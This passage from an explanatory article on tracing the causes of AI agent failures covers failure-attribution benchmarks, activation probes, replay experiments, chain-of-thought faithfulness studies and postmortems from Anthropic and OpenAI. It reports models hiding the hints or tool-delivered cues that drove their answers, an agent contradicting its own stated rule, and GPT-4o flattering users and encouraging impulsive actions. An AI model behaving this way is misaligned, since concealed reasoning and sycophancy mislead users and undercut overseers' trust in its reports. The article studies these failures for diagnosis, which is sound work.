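| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 85.4 | 80.3 |

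Judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues appear to have tested on only 63 short and 28 long runs, so a single long run changes the score for long runs by more than three percentage points. If so, GPT-5.6 Terra found 43 of the 91 labelled steps with a direct prompt, or 47 per cent, which isn't far below DeFA's 52.7 per cent on all 184 runs. This doesn't show which approach is better, because the models and the selections of runs differ.

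Bi and colleagues report that AgentScope, which checks a graph of the run for named kinds of misbehaviour, found 25.4 to 77.8 per cent of the labelled steps in the short runs and 22.4 to 34.5 per cent in the long ones. The spread in AgentScope's results is wider than most of the differences between systems.

Who&When Pro is a newer benchmark in which the errors were planted, so the location of each one is known. When GLM-5.2 read each run all at once, it found 69.7 per cent of the planted errors but only 17.9 per cent of the labelled steps in Who&When. Shorter runs can't account for the gap, because even if all 33 correct answers on Who&When came from its 126 short runs, GLM-5.2 would have been right on only 26 per cent of those runs. Planted errors may be easier to find, as they were for some methods that locate faults in programs, or the human labels in Who&When may be too uncertain for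 any method to match them closely.

### What a probe finds inside a model

Zheng and colleagues also tested, in seven small models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, whether a model that names the wrong step still encodes the right one internally. As a model processes a log, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. They took the activations at the end of every step and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish the labelled steps from the others. On new logs, they chose the step that the probe scored highest.

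For every model, the probes found the labelled step more often than the best prompt did, on both the short and the long runs. With the largest model, Qwen 7B, the probes found it 47.6 per cent of the time on the short runs, compared with 14.3 per cent for the best prompt. On the long runs, the figures were 28.6 and 7.1 per cent. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

They then tried to use the information to change the model's answer. They identified attention heads, small parts of the network that pick out relevant text, whose attention often fell on the labelled step. They took a vote among these heads and fed the result into other heads that influence the answer. This technique, which they call grafting, had higher step accuracy than the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and run length. Qwen 0.5B's accuracy rose from 23.8 to 38.1 per cent on the short runs.

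The experiment shows that the activations contain information that helps predict the label. It is weaker evidence that the models represent the cause of the failure. The probes were trained on labelled examples, which the prompted models didn't have, so a probe could have learned regularities such as how early the labelled step tends to come or which agent is usually blamed. A comparison with a classifier given only a step's position would help rule this out, but Zheng and colleagues don't report one. Grafting has a similar limitation, because the researchers used labelled examples to choose the heads.

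### Repeating a run and changing a step

None of these methods reruns the agent. AgentRx can show that a step broke a rule, and DeFA's final judge considers what would have happened if the step had been different, but both rely on a language model's reading of the transcript to decide whether the step caused the failure. Continual Search gives the model more of the record to read, and a probe predicts labels that people assigned by reading transcripts.

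Spectrum analysis adds evidence from further runs. Deng and colleagues describe FAMAS as a method that estimates how suspicious something is from the variation between repeated runs. Suppose the hotel agent answers the same request 20 times and gets it wrong 18 times. It writes the note "€120 a night" in 16 of the failed runs and in neither of the successful ones. Tarantula's formula would give this note a score of 1.00. The call to the price tool would score only 0.50, because it occurs in every run.

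That is useful for choosing a step, but it shows only that the note and the failure occur together. It also can't single out anything that all the runs share. The tool's missing currency and the gap in the prompt are both candidate faults, but neither stands out because both are also present when the agent succeeds. Someone also has to decide when steps in different runs count as the same, since "€120 a night" and "120 euros nightly" differ only in wording.

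To test a causal claim, an investigator has to change something and see what happens. Deng and colleagues cite several systems that do this. REFLECT and CausalFlow replay a run with a patched step or otherwise intervene on a step. AgenTracer uses altered replays and planted faults to create training examples, so the tests are part of preparing the training data and don't have to be repeated for each new failure.

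For the hotel run, an investigator could save everything up to step 2, write "$120 a night" as step 3, and let the agent continue 20 times. They should also run 20 continuations with the original note for comparison. If 17 succeed with the new note and 1 with the old, the note clearly made a difference. Without the second group, the investigator might credit the new note with successes that were due to chance, because an agent that usually gets a task right will often succeed on a second try wherever the replay starts.

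The wording of the new step also matters. If the investigator wrote "€108 a night, so €324 in total", the runs would succeed because the note contained the answer, and the investigator would learn little about the effect of the currency. The investigator needs the same model and tools as in the original run, and a safe copy of anything the agent can change, so that 40 runs don't make 40 real hotel bookings.

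Replaying from step 3 tests the note, which belongs to a finished run. The developer can test a candidate fault similarly, for example by adding the currency to the tool's output and rerunning the request from the beginning. If the agent then gets most of the prices right, the developer has a tested cause and a repair.

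## When the written reasoning does not show the cause

A developer can test whether the note in step 3 of the hotel run made a difference by replaying the run with a different note. Someone who only reads the trajectory has to assume that it did. Searching a trajectory for its first mistake makes sense only if the written reasoning produced the agent's actions, or at least reliably records the process that did.

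This assumption can fail when the written reasoning leaves out what caused the answer. Suppose someone asks the agent to recommend a hotel, and a tool returns some of their old emails, which praise a certain chain. The emails lead the agent to recommend one of the chain's hotels, but it writes only about the hotel's location. An investigator would check the reasoning about the location and probably ignore the emails. The assumption can also fail when the reasoning is sound but the agent's action doesn't follow it, as when an agent works out €324 in its notes and then answers "€360".

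Researchers call a model's written reasoning its chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy understanding of a model. They would still use it for communication and monitoring, but want people to verify it before relying on it as an explanation.

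### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

To test faithfulness, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints that influence their answers, using six kinds of hint and questions from two standard test collections. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete. When further training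 increased a model's use of hints to earn rewards, the model mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, for example, and another to a stolen answer key. Hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, and a judge model found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. The models acknowledged the stolen answer key most often (79.4 per cent) and a false reminder of their own earlier answer least often (35.5 per cent).

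DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its score in the earlier one. Young suggests that this is because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed between the tests. Classifying the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. These figures therefore reflect the test as much as the model, and they do not show that newer models have mostly solved the problem.

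The diagnosis also depends on which text the investigator has. Many models write private reasoning before a visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the model's answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, the private reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. A developer whose harness saves only the visible answers would lose this evidence.

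### Cues that arrive through tools

Most tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared hints in these two places in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and included a cue to the user's views. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

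For the answers that followed the user's preference, they then checked how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, it did so less often when the cue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also did so less often with raw material than with a plain summary.

A low rate does little harm if the model rarely follows the cue, so they also calculated how often a model followed it without recording the decision:

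```
unrecorded = followed × (1 − recorded)
```

If a model follows the cue in half of its answers and records the decision in 60 per cent of those, the unrecorded share is 20 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.4). The unrecorded share was higher for tool results on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Some answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, although the researchers excluded cases where the model took a firm position without any cue.

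Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information improved the records of only some of them. The instruction narrowed the difference on seven models and widened it on four. On four of those seven, the difference narrowed mostly because the records got worse for cues in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and judge whether the answer had been adapted to the user. Giving it the written reasoning as well as the answer slightly improved its detection when the cues were in user messages, but did not detectably help when they came from tools. So the written reasoning would probably not help much in tracing the hotel recommendation to the emails.

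### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false, since a short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network. When they gave models more computation when answering, the rate at which the models mentioned the hint rose to up to 90 per cent in some settings. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it. For instance, the emails could lead the agent to write about locations where the chain happens to have hotels.

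This is a good reason not to call every omission deceptive, and it means that changing the text in a replay may still change the outcome. But an investigator who needs to find the emails has the same problem whether the text is false or incomplete.

The influence may sometimes be detectable before the model has written anything. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), probes read a model's activations before it began its reasoning and predicted whether it would use a hint. They did this as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning afterwards.

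### Steps that look important

Even when the text leaves nothing out, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by having models continue from many points in their own reasoning, usually 50 times from each point. They define the advantage of a step *a* that follows the text *s* as

```
A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)
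```

where V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer when it continues from *s*, and Q(s,a) is the same probability once it has also written *a*. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about checking for an error. The first had no effect on this probability, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Few steps had much effect. On the mathematics problems, only about 2 per cent of the smallest model's steps changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Language models that read the text were poor at identifying these steps. Training them for the task helped a good deal with responses that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones. Some of that improvement may come from an easy guess, since the step that mattered in a wrong response was often the one that stated the final answer.

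When the smallest model reasoned at length and got a problem wrong, it reached the wrong answer gradually in 59 per cent of cases and mainly through one step in 24 per cent. If larger agents behave similarly, many failed runs may have no single step that mainly caused the failure.

A step can score low on this measure and still be a good place to intervene. In the hotel run, suppose that 18 of 20 continuations end in "€360" after the tool returns "120", and that 19 of 20 do after the note "€120 a night". The note's advantage is only 0.05, because the agent was already very likely to make the mistake. Yet replacing the note with "$120 a night" might reduce the wrong answers to 3 in 20.

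### A poker player that ignores its own rule

To find out whether agents act on what they write, Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker. Before each action, the agent had to write down four things:

- its equity, meaning the share of the pot it could expect to win on average;
- the pot odds, meaning the cost of staying in as a share of the resulting pot;
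- a rule from the prompt, which was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call;
- its decision.

The agents' actions almost always matched their stated decisions. When agents wrote the decision on a labelled line, the mismatch rate was 0.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a simple program inferred Haiku's decision from unlabelled text, the measured rate was 26.4 per cent, largely because agents mention several options before choosing one. A developer who finds many mismatches should therefore first check the program that counts them.

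The weaker link was between the rule and the decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and correctly restated the rule. The rule required a raise because 0.42 is well above 0.217. Haiku instead decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents", and then called.

Wang analysed 653 of Haiku's decisions that differed from a reference strategy. Haiku had misjudged its equity in 37.8 per cent of them and contradicted its own numbers and rule in 33.4 per cent. The other 28.8 per cent were borderline. All but one of the 218 contradictions were on the cautious side, which would be very unlikely if Haiku were simply bad at comparing numbers. Only 8.4 per cent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors were contradictions of this kind.

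Unlike an omitted hint, such a contradiction is visible in the trajectory, and a few lines of code could detect it. Its cause is less clear. "Marginal strength" may have changed the decision, or the model may have produced the phrase to justify a decision it was going to make anyway. Instructing the model to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats reduced the contradictions from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions, so hedging seems to be part of the cause.

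It's also debatable whether calling was a bad decision. The rule is a rough guide, and a good player might well call with that hand against several opponents. The agent departed from its specification, but its function was to win chips. The evidence is also limited. The detailed analysis covers only two models, and having to write out four labelled lines may change how a model plays.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) offers some support from a different task, in which models had to stay faithful to a source. Models that explicitly reasoned towards staying faithful almost always did. When they departed from the source, Claude usually argued first that it was misinformation, while GPT-4o most often discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the change. A reader who hadn't seen the original instruction could easily mistake Claude's argument for good judgement.

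### Locating a fault inside the model

If the text is unreliable, an investigator could try to find the fault in the network itself. An influential test of this idea concerned facts. In 2023, researchers already had a method called causal tracing for finding where a model stores a fact. It works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the values inside the network. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
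2. Add random noise to the words "Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original values in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers carried information about the fact.

Other researchers had used such results to choose which layer's weights to edit when replacing a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this was justified, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. If it was, editing a layer should have worked best for the facts that tracing located there.

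The tracing results did not predict how well the edits worked. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer people normally edited and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. With other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent.

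Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a run, but not necessarily where a change would alter the output. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that has built up in others. So the best place to make a repair may not be where the cause is, as with the cash machine, where a larger fan makes up for the heat of the sun.

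The result covers only simple facts in two fairly small models, and a habit such as filling in a missing currency may work differently. Localization can also be useful for an intervention. Zheng and colleagues, for example, improved models' answers about failed runs by using attention heads they had already located.

Newer methods try to compare a model's written reasoning with what happens inside it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes some that search internal features or circuits for the content of the reasoning, and one that removes the knowledge behind a single step to see whether the answer changes. Each method needs some standard for what the model "really" did, and so far these standards apply only to particular tasks, so an investigator can't yet assume a method that works on one kind of question will work on an agent's run.

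### Three bugs behind worse answers from Claude

Sometimes the fault is in neither the text nor the weights. In August 2025, users began to complain about the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models:

| Failure | Error | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | a request in the queue of a server set up for very long inputs | the routing logic | new routing logic |
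| Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious mistakes in code | a high probability for a token that didn't belong there | a wrong configuration on some servers | return to the old configuration |
| Worse answers from Haiku 3.5, and possibly other models | the most probable token missing from the list of candidates | a compiler bug in a fast, approximate search for likely tokens | an exact search instead |

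The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour. An investigator who asked what had changed that day would have found the routine change but not the original fault.

The compiler bug's history starts in December 2024, when Anthropic added a workaround because its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August, its engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had been masking a different bug in the compiler. That bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so it was an elusive fault in the 2004 sense. Anthropic replaced the approximate search in its own code while it worked with the compiler's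 developers on a fix. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the August change there too, in effect acting on a hypothesized fault.

A transcript from those weeks might show where a Thai word appeared in an English sentence. Someone looking for the responsible step would choose that one and blame the model, although its weights were fine. Replaying the run on a healthy server would probably produce a good answer even if nobody corrected that step. With the routing fault, retries in the same conversation might keep failing, because later messages usually went to the same wrong server.

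Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random. Comparing reports from many users helped to separate the bugs, a comparison nobody could have made from a single trajectory.

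### Flattery from GPT-4o

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The problem was in the model's weights, but it came from training. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. Willison (2025) had found the first explanation thin, but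 he compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage, written instead about a "personality bug".

The failure was a reply that encouraged, say, an impulsive decision. If the system is only the deployed model, the fault was a tendency to flatter in its weights, which was dormant when someone asked for a sum and active when someone wanted approval. The error was whatever state of the network made the flattering reply likely in that conversation. If the system also includes OpenAI's training process, the fault was the mix of rewards, and the tendency to flatter was one of its effects. No conversation with the model could have shown how OpenAI had weighted those rewards.

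An investigator could go back further, to the decision to release the update. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial also shows how hard it can be to establish that a failure has occurred. Many of those users were apparently satisfied with the service. OpenAI judged the behaviour against its published principles, which discourage sycophancy, and against what it thought users needed.

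It made the repair in stages. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the harm quickly without changing the weights. On Monday it began to restore the model's previous version, which took about a day. It then set out to add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

Going back to the old version removed the whole update, so it couldn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without one of the changes. Since each change had seemed harmless on its own, a proper test would have to compare models trained with different combinations of them.
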